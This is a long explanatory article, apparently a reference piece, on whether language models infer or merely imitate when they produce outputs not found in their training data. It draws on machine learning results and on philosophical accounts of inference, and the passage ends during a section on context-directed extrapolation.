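# Whether neural models infer or imitate when they go beyond their training data

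## What does it mean for a model to go beyond its training data?

A neural language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from a large body of text and then produces new text. Much of what it produces appears nowhere in the text it learned from, such as the answer to a new sum, a summary of a new document, or sometimes the title of a book that does not exist. Some researchers hold that at least some of these outputs are inferences, meaning conclusions that the model reaches because evidence or premises support them. Others call them mimicry, meaning text that the model produces because it resembles training examples, whether or not anything supports it. The same dispute arises for other neural networks, but language models are now its main subject.

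### Learning to predict the next token

Software first splits the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then computes a penalty, called the loss, which is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the text reads "water boils at 100 degrees Celsius" and the model gave "Celsius" a probability of 1/4, the loss at that token is 2 bits. At a probability of 1/2, it would be 1 bit. The program slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to lower the loss, then moves on to more text. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct next token is already in it.

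This is less narrow than it sounds. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole document, or in logarithms

log D(t₁ … tₘ) = Σᵢ log D(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

where D is the model and the t's are tokens. As Kalai and Vempala (2023) point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, a next-token predictor is therefore the same mathematical object as a probability distribution over documents. The goal of this first stage, pretraining, is to match the distribution that the training documents came from, and that distribution includes documents the model has never met. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, consider a model that only recites training documents at random. If its documents contained no errors, it would make none either, but it would fail at the task. Some movement beyond the data is part of what training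 asks for.

A model's training data includes the material from every stage of its training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The models were then trained in shorter stages, first on material chosen for mathematics, code and general knowledge, then on long documents. After that came post-training, in which developers use worked examples, comparisons between better and worse answers, and rewards for correct solutions to turn a text predictor into an assistant.

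A model's parameters cannot hold a full copy of its training data. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured capacity by training small models on random strings, which have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports roughly 0.8 bits, so the rate depends on the set-up, but in both cases capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. At the higher rate, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 could memorise about 3 gigabytes. Its pretraining text is some 7,500 times as large, at 23.7 terabytes by the estimate in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026). Text compresses well, so the real gap is smaller, and the 3.6-bit figure comes from models about a thousand times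 smaller than Olmo 3, but the model still cannot store most of the text. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text instead of random strings, the models memorised until they reached capacity, and then reusable patterns began to replace memory of individual examples.

Three gigabytes is also enough to hold the text of a few thousand novels. A model without room for the whole corpus could still have memorised any particular sentence in it.

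Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines generalisation as the ability to make correct predictions on data the model has not seen before. For example, a model generalises when it correctly solves an addition problem that was not in its training data. The term applies whether the model inferred the answer or imitated its training data, because the definition only requires the prediction to be correct.

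### Kinds of gap

A gap is something that a user asks a model for and that its training data do not state. Gaps differ a good deal in what is missing:

- An unseen instance of a seen pattern. The training text compares many pairs of numbers, but it may never mention that 572 is less than 120,523, an example from Kalai and Vempala.
- An unstated fact that follows from stated ones. One document dates a bridge to 1890, another mentions that the railway station opened ten years after the bridge, and no document gives a date for the station.
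- A missing rule or construction. Somebody deletes from the corpus every sentence built like "the more you read, the more you know", trains a model on the rest, and checks whether it treats such sentences as good English.
- A missing period or field. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained models only on text from before 1931 and then set them problems in Python, a programming language of the 1990s. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, built a similar model with an earlier cutoff.

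Outsiders cannot check whether something is missing from the training data of most commercial models, because the developers keep that data secret. One exception is Olmo 3, whose developers released the data from every stage of training.

For the question of inference, it matters more whether a gap is derivable or arbitrary. A gap is derivable if other things in the training data imply the correct answer or make it probable, as they do for the date of the station. It is arbitrary if nothing else in the data bears on the answer. Kalai and Vempala make nearly the same distinction between systematic facts, which a model can predict by learning the underlying rules, and arbitrary ones, such as what someone named Alexa Wilkins had for lunch last Tuesday. Birthdays are the standard example of arbitrary facts. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only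 if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. If no document gives the date, a model can't work it out by reasoning over the documents, so it can only decline or guess.

The line between what follows from the training data and what doesn't is not sharp. Kalai finished a doctorate in 2001, which makes a birth in the 1970s likely but gives no evidence about the day. A conclusion can also follow from the data and still be very hard to reach, just as a theorem follows from its axioms even if the proof takes centuries to find. A model trained only on text from before 1931 would have both kinds of gap, since that text has some bearing on how a helicopter might work (Sikorsky's patent dates from 1935) but none on the winning number in a 1950 lottery.

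Arbitrary gaps are useful for detecting leakage into the training data. A model should be able to fill them correctly only by luck, so if it does so repeatedly, the missing material was most likely in the training data after all. An early version of talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list laws from his first term, which Levine and colleagues attributed to imperfect filtering of their corpus.

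### Why the data alone do not fix the filling

Even when missing values can be derived from the training data, the values a learner fills in depend on something besides that data. For example, two learners could be given the points (0, 0), (1, 1), (4, 4) and (5, 5), with nothing between x = 1 and x = 4. One fits the straight line y = x. The other stores the points and, for any new x, copies the y of the nearest stored point.

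| x | Data | Line | Copier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | none | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | none | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Both learners have zero error on the data, but they disagree at 2 and 3. More data at 0, 1, 4 and 5 will not distinguish between them, because both will still have zero error.

Smooth curves that fit all four data points can disagree with each other as badly as the line and the copier do. For any number k, adding k times x(x − 1)(x − 4)(x − 5) to the line keeps the fit perfect, because the product is zero at all four points. At x = 2 and x = 3 the product equals 12, so the answers there become 2 + 12k and 3 + 12k. With k = 1/4 they are 5 and 6, and a suitable k will produce any value at x = 2. Most people prefer the line because it is simple, and they may well be right, but that preference does not come from the four points. Machine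 learning researchers call it an inductive bias, a learner's tendency to favour some patterns over others that fit equally well. Any judgement that a filling is "probable given the data" depends on some such bias.

Language models show the same thing. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on strings of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as ab, aabb and aaabbb. These strings obey two rules: they have equal numbers of a's and b's, and no a follows a b. They then gave the model openings such as "abaa", which already break the ordering rule and so never occur in training. The model completed 43.7% of these strings with equal numbers of a's and b's, for instance by adding two b's, up from zero before training. Two further models, one given helpful extra training and the other sabotaged extra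 training, reached the same minimal loss on test strings but behaved very differently on the broken openings.

The loss doesn't measure what a model does after an opening that never occurs in training, so it cannot by itself have produced the 43.7%, which Reizinger and colleagues attribute to inductive bias. The figure is also hard to interpret as a measure of correctness, because the grammar has no correct continuation for "abaa". Matching the numbers of a's and b's is correct only if one decides that the counting rule should still apply after the ordering rule has been broken.

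### Interpolation, extrapolation and the convex hull

On a number line, interpolation means estimating a value between known points, and extrapolation means estimating one beyond them. In the example above, x = 2 calls for interpolation and x = 9 for extrapolation. Extrapolation is usually considered harder, so one possible test of whether a model goes beyond its data is whether it extrapolates.

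When each example has many measurements, "between" the data points usually means inside their convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all. If the data points were pins in a board, the hull would be the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. More precisely, a point lies in the hull if it is a weighted average of data points with no negative weights. A model interpolates when its input lies inside the hull and extrapolates when it lies outside.

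Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that on this definition interpolation practically never happens. They start from a theorem about N points scattered evenly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the chance that a new point falls inside the hull of the others goes to 1 if N is larger than 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N is smaller. The theorem describes a limit, so the thresholds for particular values of d are only a guide. The threshold is about 50 points for 20 dimensions and about 11 trillion for 100. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a point in 784 dimensions, where the threshold is around 10^115, far more images than anyone could collect.

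A point inside the convex hull of the training data cannot be more extreme than all the data in any direction, a condition that is harder to meet in high-dimensional spaces because they have so many directions. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains this geometrically. In high dimensions, nearly all the volume of a body lies close to its surface, so even new examples from the same source as the training data tend to fall outside the hull.

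Much the same happens with real images. Balestriero and colleagues ran photographs through a trained image network, which turns each one into 512 numbers, and kept a random subset of those numbers. When they kept 10, 90% of test photographs from the ImageNet collection fell inside the hull of the training photographs. When they kept 20, 26% did, and when they kept 30, 1% did.

An image classifier "extrapolates" on practically every photograph it labels correctly, very likely including a training photograph with a little noise added. A criterion for extrapolation that nearly everything meets can't separate inference from imitation. For text, the criterion of producing a new string is just as easy to meet. Twelve items on a shopping list can be arranged in 479 million different orders, so a shuffled list is quite likely a string that nobody has written before, and producing one takes no reasoning.

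*Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot, 2022) disputes the claim that networks always extrapolate. Bonnasse-Gahot argues that the raw number of dimensions is misleading because a network's internal activity varies along only a few. He compressed the 128 numbers in a network's last hidden layer to 8 or even 4 and found that the network still classified about as well. In this compressed space, the vast majority of test images lay inside the hull of the training data. Closeness to a training image also predicted accuracy better than being inside the hull did. The experiments cover small networks on two simple image collections, and language models may differ. But they show that the same input can fall inside or outside the hull depending on the space in which the hull is drawn. This is a further reason not to rely much on the hull,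 and closeness to particular training examples looks more useful to measure.

### The word "inference"

In engineering, inference means running a trained model. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes a Google chip built for inference, and equates training with development and inference with production. During inference, the chip only reads the model's parameters. A chatbot that recites a memorised poem is performing inference in this sense.

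In statistics, inference means drawing conclusions from a sample about a population or about the process that produced the data. Pretraining fits that description fairly well, since it estimates a distribution over documents from a sample of documents. In this sense, every language model is a product of statistical inference, even one that only imitates. A trained model can also do something similar while it is running. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial, 2025) gives the prompt "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", to which a language model will answer 12. The two examples suggest a rule, which is to add the numbers and then add one, and the model follows it with its parameters fixed.

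The law uses "infer" more broadly still. The EU's AI Act defines an AI system partly by its capacity to infer, and the European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) take this to cover both producing outputs and deriving a model from data. A spam filter that learns from labelled emails therefore counts as inferring. The guidelines also cite an international standard that defines inference as reasoning from known premises to conclusions. This is less strict than it sounds, because a note to the definition allows raw data as a premise.

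None of these usages settles whether a model infers in the disputed sense. In *Ask a Techspert*, McHugh-Johnson (2025) asked the Google product manager Niranjan Hira whether inference in AI means coming to a conclusion from the information one has. Hira answered "Kind of, yes" and explained it as pattern matching, in which an American audience given "peanut butter and" will supply "jelly". For an engineer this is a good example of inference, but it is an equally good example of mimicry, because the phrase is familiar and nothing in "peanut butter" is a reason to believe "jelly". Inference in the disputed sense requires the model to reach its conclusion because of the support for it, and most of the philosophical difficulty is in explaining what that "because" means.

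## What makes a conclusion an inference and not an imitation?

Suppose A, B and C are towns. One document in a model's training data contains the sentence "A is north of B", another contains "B is north of C", and none compares A with C. A user asks whether A or C is farther north, and the model answers that A is north of C. The model has correctly filled a derivable gap. It may have combined the two sentences. Or it may have learned from many sentences about A that "is north of" often follows the name, and then added the other town in the question. Philosophers have proposed several criteria for inference, mostly with people in mind, and whether this model made an inference depends on which criterion is used.

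### Deduction, induction and abduction

In 1878 the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce used a bag of beans to distinguish three forms of inference. His examples rearrange a rule (all the beans from this bag are white), a case (these beans are from this bag) and a result (these beans are white). Deduction infers the result from the rule and the case. Induction infers the rule from the case and the result. Abduction, which Peirce at first called hypothesis, infers the case from the rule and the result. The beans are white, as they would be if they came from this bag, so perhaps they did. Peirce later described abduction as starting from a surprising fact. If a hypothesis would make that fact a matter of course, there is reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true.

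With the towns, the three forms look like this:

| Form | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Whatever is north of a second town is also north of every town that the second is north of. A is north of B, and B is north of C. | A is north of C. |
| Induction | In every trio of towns so far, when the first was north of the second and the second north of the third, the first was north of the third. | The same holds for all trios of towns. |
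| Abduction | Towns farther north tend to have colder winters. A has colder winters than C. | A is probably north of C. |

Only deduction guarantees a true conclusion from true premises. The abduction fails, for instance, if A is colder because it lies high in the mountains. The deduction needs a rule about "north of" because the same pattern does not hold for every relation. If Ann is the mother of Beth and Beth is the mother of Carol, Ann is not the mother of Carol. Nobody programs the rule into a language model, so a model that deduces where A lies has probably learned it from examples, by induction. Whether language models can reason abductively is more contentious. Some researchers hold that they only appear to, and the AI researcher Tom Zahavy uses Einstein's work to argue for a limit of this kind.

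Peirce's forms classify arguments by their premises and conclusions, not by how someone reached the conclusion. In *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, the philosopher Paul Boghossian (2018) distinguishes an argument, which is a set of propositions, from an inference, which is a movement of thought. A pupil who copies "A is north of C" from a neighbour's exercise book has written down the conclusion of a valid argument without inferring it.

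### The taking condition

In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) considers someone who wakes up, remembers that it rained last night, knows that if it rained, the streets are wet, and concludes that the streets are wet. For this to be an inference, Boghossian argues, the earlier thoughts must do more than precede the conclusion or even cause it. He borrows an example from Alvin Plantinga in which a man sees Aline, and his belief that he sees her makes him drop his coffee. The coffee stains his shirt, and he comes to believe that his shirt is stained. His belief about Aline helped cause his belief about the shirt, but he did not infer the second from the first.

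Even a direct causal link between two thoughts does not make the second an inference from the first. Boghossian imagines a habitually depressed man who, whenever he thinks that he is having fun, immediately thinks how much suffering there is in the world. The first thought leads directly to the second, but only by association.

Boghossian, following the logician Gottlob Frege, argues that inference also requires the thinker to take the premises to support the conclusion and to draw the conclusion because of that. He calls this the taking condition. The premises need not really support the conclusion, since people can reason badly. In favour of the condition, he notes that a mathematician would be disturbed to hear that a step in a proof was only probable, while a scientist might not mind, because they took their premises to give different kinds of support. He also points out that almost nobody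 could infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the axioms of arithmetic, although it follows from them, because an ordinary person cannot see the axioms as supporting the theorem without the proof. If a language model states the theorem straight after the axioms, the obvious explanation is that it has memorised the theorem.

In his later paper, Boghossian rules out machines altogether. He holds that inference, in the sense that matters to the theory of knowledge, makes the premises a person's reasons, so that others can judge the reasoning good or bad and hold the person responsible for it. People do not hold machines responsible for their reasoning, though they may blame the designers, builders or users. By this standard the model with the towns does not infer. But the verdict would be the same whether the model combined the two sentences or answered out of habit, and the dispute about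 mimicry is about which of these it did. Boghossian allows that transitions sensitive to content may well account for what people call inference in animals and machines, but he does not count them as inference in his sense.

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes another way to reach the same verdict. Some accounts of inference require a reasoner to have beliefs, and philosophers disagree about whether language models have any. This requirement may be too strong even for people, because, as Wright (2012) observes in a reply to Boghossian, they also infer from suppositions and from propositions they think false, to see what follows. A reasoner therefore need not believe that A is north of B, though it still has to represent the claim somehow.

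### The Tortoise's regress

Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* raises a difficulty for the taking condition. The original uses two sides of a triangle, but the towns work just as well. The Tortoise accepts that A is north of B and that B is north of C, but not yet that A is north of C. Achilles points out that if both premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise accepts this too, once Achilles has written it in his notebook as a third premise, but asks why anyone who accepts all three must accept the conclusion. Achilles answers that if the three are true, the conclusion must be true, and has to write that down as well. Months later they are still adding premises, and the Tortoise counts a thousand and one steps.

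If taking the premises to support the conclusion is a belief that they do, that belief acts as another premise. The thinker would then also have to take the enlarged set of premises to support the conclusion, and so on without end. Boghossian saw this, and in 2012 he tried other accounts of taking. The most promising was that a thinker takes the premises to support the conclusion by following a rule. But to follow a rule, a person seems to have to work out what it requires in the present case, which is another inference. He concluded that rule-following probably has no further analysis.

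By 2018 Boghossian thought he had an answer to the regress. In his view, people see by intuition, without inferring it, that certain premises support a conclusion. A general state of mind can then guide what someone does without further inference, as when a tennis player intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to the left. Drawing on the philosopher Eric Marcus, Melis (2026) objects in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology* that if an inference needs an attitude to support it, that attitude will need support too. Wright would drop the requirement for such an attitude. Melis warns that doing so can make inference look like something that merely happens to reasoners, when to them it feels like something they do.

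The regress also applies to machines. Adding the sentence "if A is north of B and B is north of C, then A is north of C" to the training data gives the model one more sentence to learn from. Something in the model must still produce the conclusion from the premises, and another stored sentence cannot do that. Similarly, an ordinary computer needs a processor to carry out the instructions in its program.

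In *Inferential Transitions*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum base their account of inference on working rules of this kind. Their central concept is the "bare inferential transition", a step between language-like mental representations that follows a rule built into the system's architecture. They argue that such steps are enough for implicit taking. On their account, the model might infer if it had a general procedure that accepted any two "north of" facts that shared a town and produced the third. Millière and Buckner consider it an open question whether the internal states of language models have the sentence-like structure that the account requires.

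### Weaker accounts

In *Inference without Reckoning*, Siegel argues that people often infer without being able to tell what they are responding to. In one of her examples, a customer at a post office comes to think that the clerk is kind. The customer is responding to the clerk's tone of voice, facial expressions and way of handling packages, but could not name these cues or any generalisation that links them to kindness. Siegel counts this as an inference because the conclusion can be well or badly founded, depending on how good the cues are.

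On her account, inference is a distinctive way of responding to information. If someone looks for a passport in three rooms and then comes to believe that it is nowhere in the house, but the belief is not a response to the search, they have not inferred it. Inference also differs from association, which is a response to concepts. A person who associates salt with pepper may think of pepper after any thought about salt, whether it is that the soup needs more or that salt on the roads prevents skidding. An inference, however, depends on what the person thinks about salt.

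This distinction fits the towns well, because a model that responds only to the words "A" and "north" is associating, while one that responds to the information that A is north of B may be inferring. But Siegel does not define the inferential response in other terms, and she is writing about people whose conclusions reflect on their rationality, so applying her account to a language model stretches it. The line can be hard to draw even with people. Siegel thinks the depressed man in Boghossian's story does infer on many ways of filling in the story, for example from the thought that his having fun is an anomaly.

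In *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*, Shea looks for a position between Boghossian's and the view that mere causation is enough. He proposes that an epistemic feeling, a sense that the conclusion follows, fills the role of taking without being a belief about the premises. The nearest equivalent in the model would be an internal signal that marks the step from the two sentences to the answer as sound and affects whether the model gives that answer.

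The philosopher Cameron Buckner sets a still weaker requirement for inference. *Do animals think rationally?* (Kever, 2017) reports his argument that various animal species make rational decisions without a human-like language. Millière and Buckner explain that this "lower bound" on inference needs neither sentences nor logical rules. An animal can infer by judging similarities between rich representations, such as mental maps, with rules of thumb that suit its environment. A language model would qualify if it applied general, structure-sensitive procedures instead of activating memorised input-output pairs. So if the model placed the three towns on something like an internal scale from south to north and read the answer off it, it would be inferring on this account, even if the network contained no rules of logic.

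Psychologists who study animals have long had to separate inference from association by experiment. Melis describes a test that the psychologist Josep Call ran with great apes. The experimenter shows an ape two empty cups, puts up a screen, and hides food in one of the cups behind it. The experimenter then removes the screen and shows the ape that one cup is empty. Many apes immediately choose the other cup without checking it first. Success on the first trial counts as a sign of inference because associative learning is usually gradual. Still, Buckner notes in *Two Approaches to the Distinction between Cognition and 'Mere Association'* that, under the field's standard method, researchers accept a cognitive explanation only after ruling out associative ones. With a language model, it is difficult even to establish that a trial is the first, because the answer about A and C must not have appeared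 in the training data.

### Block's lookup table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that behaves intelligently without being intelligent. Its programmers write out and store every sensible conversation of up to, say, an hour. When the user types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line. Its replies are sensible, but it doesn't work any of them out. Block thought all the intelligence belonged to the programmers.

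If such a machine is possible, two systems can behave identically in every conversation even though one reasons and the other only looks up its answers in a table. The table would give the right answer about A and C, and sensible replies to any follow-up question about how it reached that answer. More questions of the same kind could not reveal the difference, because the table contains those answers too. An investigator would have to look at how the machine produces its answers.

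The usual reply is that the table of conversations could not exist. If a conversation is only 100 tokens long and just ten tokens would be sensible at each point, the table has to store 10^100 conversations. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so each atom would have to hold 10^20 conversations. A real model can store far less. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 could memorise 3 gigabytes, which is some six million exchanges of 500 bytes each.

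Training text also contains only a tiny fraction of the questions a model could be asked. If there are ten choices for each token, there are 10^20 possible 20-token questions. Even if a new question began at every one of Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens, the text would contain fewer than one in ten million of them. People ask some questions much more often than others, so the share of actual questions with a stored answer is higher. But Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought*, is right that there is not enough training data in the world for language models to answer in general by copying. He adds that even a model that answered with a passage from its training data would have to solve a hard inference problem to choose the passage. In his view, the only exception is when the prompt and the answer occur together in the training data as one sequence.

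Block anticipated the objection about size and replied that his argument requires only that the machine be possible in principle. That seems correct as a point about what intelligence is. For real systems, however, the calculation makes a complete table a very poor explanation of open-ended conversation. Inference is not the only alternative explanation. Millière and Buckner describe a more sophisticated sceptic, who accepts that language models produce new text but holds that they interpolate between memorised examples.

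The calculation is also much weaker evidence of inference when the subject is narrow. A thousand towns form 499,500 pairs, and one bit per pair is enough to record which town is farther north. The whole table would take up about 62 kilobytes, which any language model could hold, so the model might well answer the question about A and C from a stored entry.

But something must have produced that entry, since the training data do not contain it. In Block's machine, the programmers worked out the entries. In the language model, training may have combined the two sentences and stored the result, in which case an inference could have taken place before anyone asked the question. Or the model could store a thousand positions, one per town, and compare two of them when a user asks. This needs far fewer entries than the table of pairs, and comparing positions is the kind of general procedure that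 Buckner's lower bound requires.

### Goodman's "grue"

Another argument against counting a model's answers as inferences is that they reflect the network's tendencies as well as the evidence. As the line and the copier showed, two learners can fit the same points and give different answers everywhere in between. Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) contains the best-known demonstration that every inductive step, including those people make, depends on more than the evidence.

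Goodman defined a new colour word, "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. The two hypotheses differ about emeralds that nobody examines before the date, which would be green under the first and blue under the second.

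Whether "green" or "grue" looks simpler depends on the vocabulary one starts from. The definition of "grue" mentions a date, which can make the word seem artificial. Goodman replied by defining "bleen" as blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", as grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise. Goodman favoured "green" for making predictions because it is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it, and words for the same things, in many more past predictions.

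A hypothesis like "all emeralds are grue" can be made about the towns too. A model may have been trained on thousands of trios in which "north of" carried over from the first town to the third. These examples fit the hypothesis that it always carries over, but they fit equally well the hypothesis that it carries over in exactly those trios whose third fact appears in the training data. Only the first hypothesis puts A north of C. A model that gives this answer has favoured the first hypothesis, and no amount of training text could have ruled out the second, because it makes an exception of any trio whose third fact the text leaves out.

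People who expect the next emerald to be green also rely on built-in preferences among hypotheses. If such preferences ruled out inference, nobody would ever make an inductive inference. So a network's biases, whether from its architecture or its training procedure, do not by themselves show that it only imitates.

Some biases count against a model because they take the place of evidence. Suppose the model always says the town the user mentions first is farther north. It will be right about "A or C" and wrong about "C or A", and it would give the same answers if it had never read about B. By contrast, a preference for the hypothesis that "north of" is transitive gives no answer about A and C until the model has read that A is north of B and B is north of C.

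### Three graded criteria

These arguments suggest three criteria of increasing strength. The weakest is that the data imply the output or make it probable. It doesn't depend on how the model arrived at the output, so a coin toss between "A" and "C" would meet it half the time.

The next is that the output causally depends on the supporting evidence. A researcher could test this by deleting one of the two sentences, training the model again and seeing whether the answer changes. This test is too easy, because a model can pass it by recombining the sentences. Suppose it starts its answer with A because one sentence has A before "is north of", and ends it with C because the other has C after "is north of". Its answer depends on both sentences. But if the second sentence were "D is north of C", the model would still answer that A is north of C, although the data would no longer support that.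 As with the spilled coffee, the evidence causes the conclusion in the wrong way. The answer has to depend on what makes the sentences support it, which here is that both mention B.

Researchers can also look for dependence inside the network. Millière and Buckner require that a model use the information it carries, and they cite experiments that erased information about singular and plural from a model's internal activity. The model then became worse at matching verbs to their subjects, which is strong evidence that it had been using the information. Researchers could similarly erase whatever records B's position and see whether the answer about A and C becomes less accurate.

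The most demanding criterion, and the hardest to test, is that the system treats the evidence as support. If asked for its reasons, a model might output that A is north of B and B is north of C. But Boghossian argues that even when people readily cite something as their reason, this is only evidence that it was the reason. The model could have produced the answer out of habit and the explanation afterwards.

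A model infers in a looser sense if it meets the criteria of support and dependence, and in a stricter sense if it also treats the evidence as support. An answer that does not depend on the evidence in the right way is mimicry or luck, even if it is correct. This scale applies only to good inferences. Someone who reasons from premises that do not support the conclusion fails the criterion of support, but is still inferring on Boghossian's and Siegel's accounts.

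| Criterion | Verdict on "A is north of C" |
|---|---|
| The data support the output | Met, however the model produced the answer |
| The output causally depends on the supporting evidence | Unknown from the answer alone; met if the model stops giving it when the two sentences no longer share a town |
| The system treats the evidence as support | Not met for Boghossian, who excludes machines; possibly met for Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, if a built-in general rule takes the model from the two sentences to the answer |

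## Why do some researchers call it mimicry, and what is the reply?

Some researchers think a model that answers "A is north of C" must be doing so out of something like habit. They base this argument on how developers train language models and what the training text contains, so more correct answers do not refute it.

### Trained only to predict text

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) gave the mimicry view its best-known slogan, "stochastic parrot". The paper describes a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words from its training data, according to how likely they are to occur together, "but without any reference to meaning". "Stochastic" means that chance plays a part. Much of the paper is about other dangers, such as the biases that models pick up from the web.

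Bender and colleagues argue that a language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings, and that a model's training text contains only the forms. People who talk to each other also intend to convey something, and each keeps track of what the other knows and wants. A model never shared thoughts with a listener during training, so the researchers conclude that it produces text without any such intention. As Bender put it in a University of Washington news article, "It has no idea what it's saying." On their account, the text seems coherent because readers interpret it as they would a person's.

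If this is right, it rules out understanding in the everyday sense, but not every kind of inference. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, give the example of "tickle", a word that a language model can use without ever having felt a tickle. But a person who has never felt one can still conclude, from "Ann tickled Beth" and "Beth laughs whenever anyone tickles her", that Beth laughed. A simple computer program could reach the same conclusion by rearranging symbols, and this would count as inference in the looser sense because its answer would depend on both premises in the right way.

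A blunter argument is that the model only predicts tokens, because developers train it to predict the next one. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, point out that this is a separate claim from calling the model a parrot. Real parrots copy sounds without predicting anything, and a system that predicts words might in principle be sensitive to their meaning.

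Millière and Buckner call the step from "trained to predict tokens" to "only predicts tokens" the redescription fallacy. The training objective determines how the training program scores a model, but not how the model achieves that score. If the training text contains many sums, a model can lower its loss by memorising them or by learning to add, and its loss on those sums may be the same either way, just as the line and the copier both had zero error. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) makes the similar point that complicated intermediate objectives can emerge from a simple one. The reply shows that a model may have learned to add, but gives no reason to think that any particular model did.

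The blunt argument also leaves out post-training. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber compare language models to Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner. They argue that it became a toy because its manufacturer started to develop it as one, adding colours and moulds. Many people use WD-40 as a lubricant, but it is still a water displacer because the company never reworked the basic product for lubrication. Language models are like Play-Doh because developers go on to optimise them for answering questions and giving advice. This is a good reason to call a chatbot a question answerer. But developers could optimise a system for answering questions and end up with a better mimic, so the comparison doesn't settle how a chatbot answers them.

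A true low-level description of a system also doesn't rule out a true higher-level one. Gilestro (2026), in *The Mimicry Trap*, observes that a brain, at its most basic level, only propagates electrochemical signals, and no single neuron reasons. If only predicting tokens meant that a model can't reason, only propagating signals would mean that people can't either. Calling a model "just token prediction" also involves choosing a level of description, since one could go lower and say that the model only multiplies numbers. Still, some systems are as simple as their low-level description suggests, and a higher-level description needs its own evidence.

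### Reasoning that is already in the text

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, accept that language models often produce what looks like abduction. They distinguish weak abduction, which only proposes a plausible hypothesis, from strong abduction, which also compares hypotheses and picks the one that best explains the evidence. Much human writing, such as encyclopedia articles and scientific papers, records the results of such reasoning by setting out evidence and then offering an explanation. A model trained on this writing learns what explanations look like, and Floridi and colleagues argue that it can then reproduce them without doing any abduction.

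In one of their invented examples, a user asks why a car might not start on a cold morning. The model suggests a weak battery or thickened oil, then says that, based on the user's description, the battery is most likely. A mechanic might say the same after weighing the possibilities, but on the researchers' account, the model has learned from many explanations of car trouble that people usually finish by naming the most likely cause. The example supports their case even better than they point out, because the user has described only the cold. Such answers usually include a phrase like "based on your description", but here there is hardly any evidence for it to refer to.

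Floridi and colleagues say that people who see smoke infer a real fire, while a language model produces the word "fire" because "smoke" and "fire" occur together as cause and effect. But someone who reads about smoke in a letter also has only words to go on, and can still infer a fire. Floridi and colleagues would answer that the reader has encountered real fires and the model has not. That is a real difference in how the two learned about smoke, but people also draw conclusions about things they know only from reading, such as the inside of the sun.

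People also learn to reason partly by imitation. A trainee mechanic hears hundreds of diagnoses before making one, and picks up both the causes of faults and the way to present them. As Gilestro says, nobody asks mathematicians to prove that they never met a similar problem as students, since meeting such problems is how they learned to do mathematics. Learning from records of human reasoning therefore does not rule out that a model reasons, but it does not prove it either, since some trainees only ever learn to sound like mechanics.

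The important question is whether the model picks an explanation because it fits the evidence. In another of their examples, Alice finds Bob unconscious on the kitchen floor beside a spilt cup of coffee, and the model favours the hypothesis that he slipped on the spill. If the cup were standing full on the table, that hypothesis would no longer fit. Someone reasoning from the evidence would then drop it, while a system that only reproduced familiar stories about kitchen accidents might keep it.

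### Extrapolating from priors

Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues reject both "parrot" and "reasoner" as descriptions of language models. They propose that the models do "context-directed extrapolation". During training, a model acquires priors, meaning expectations about what usually goes with what. The prompt determines which priors are relevant, and the model extends them to the case at hand.

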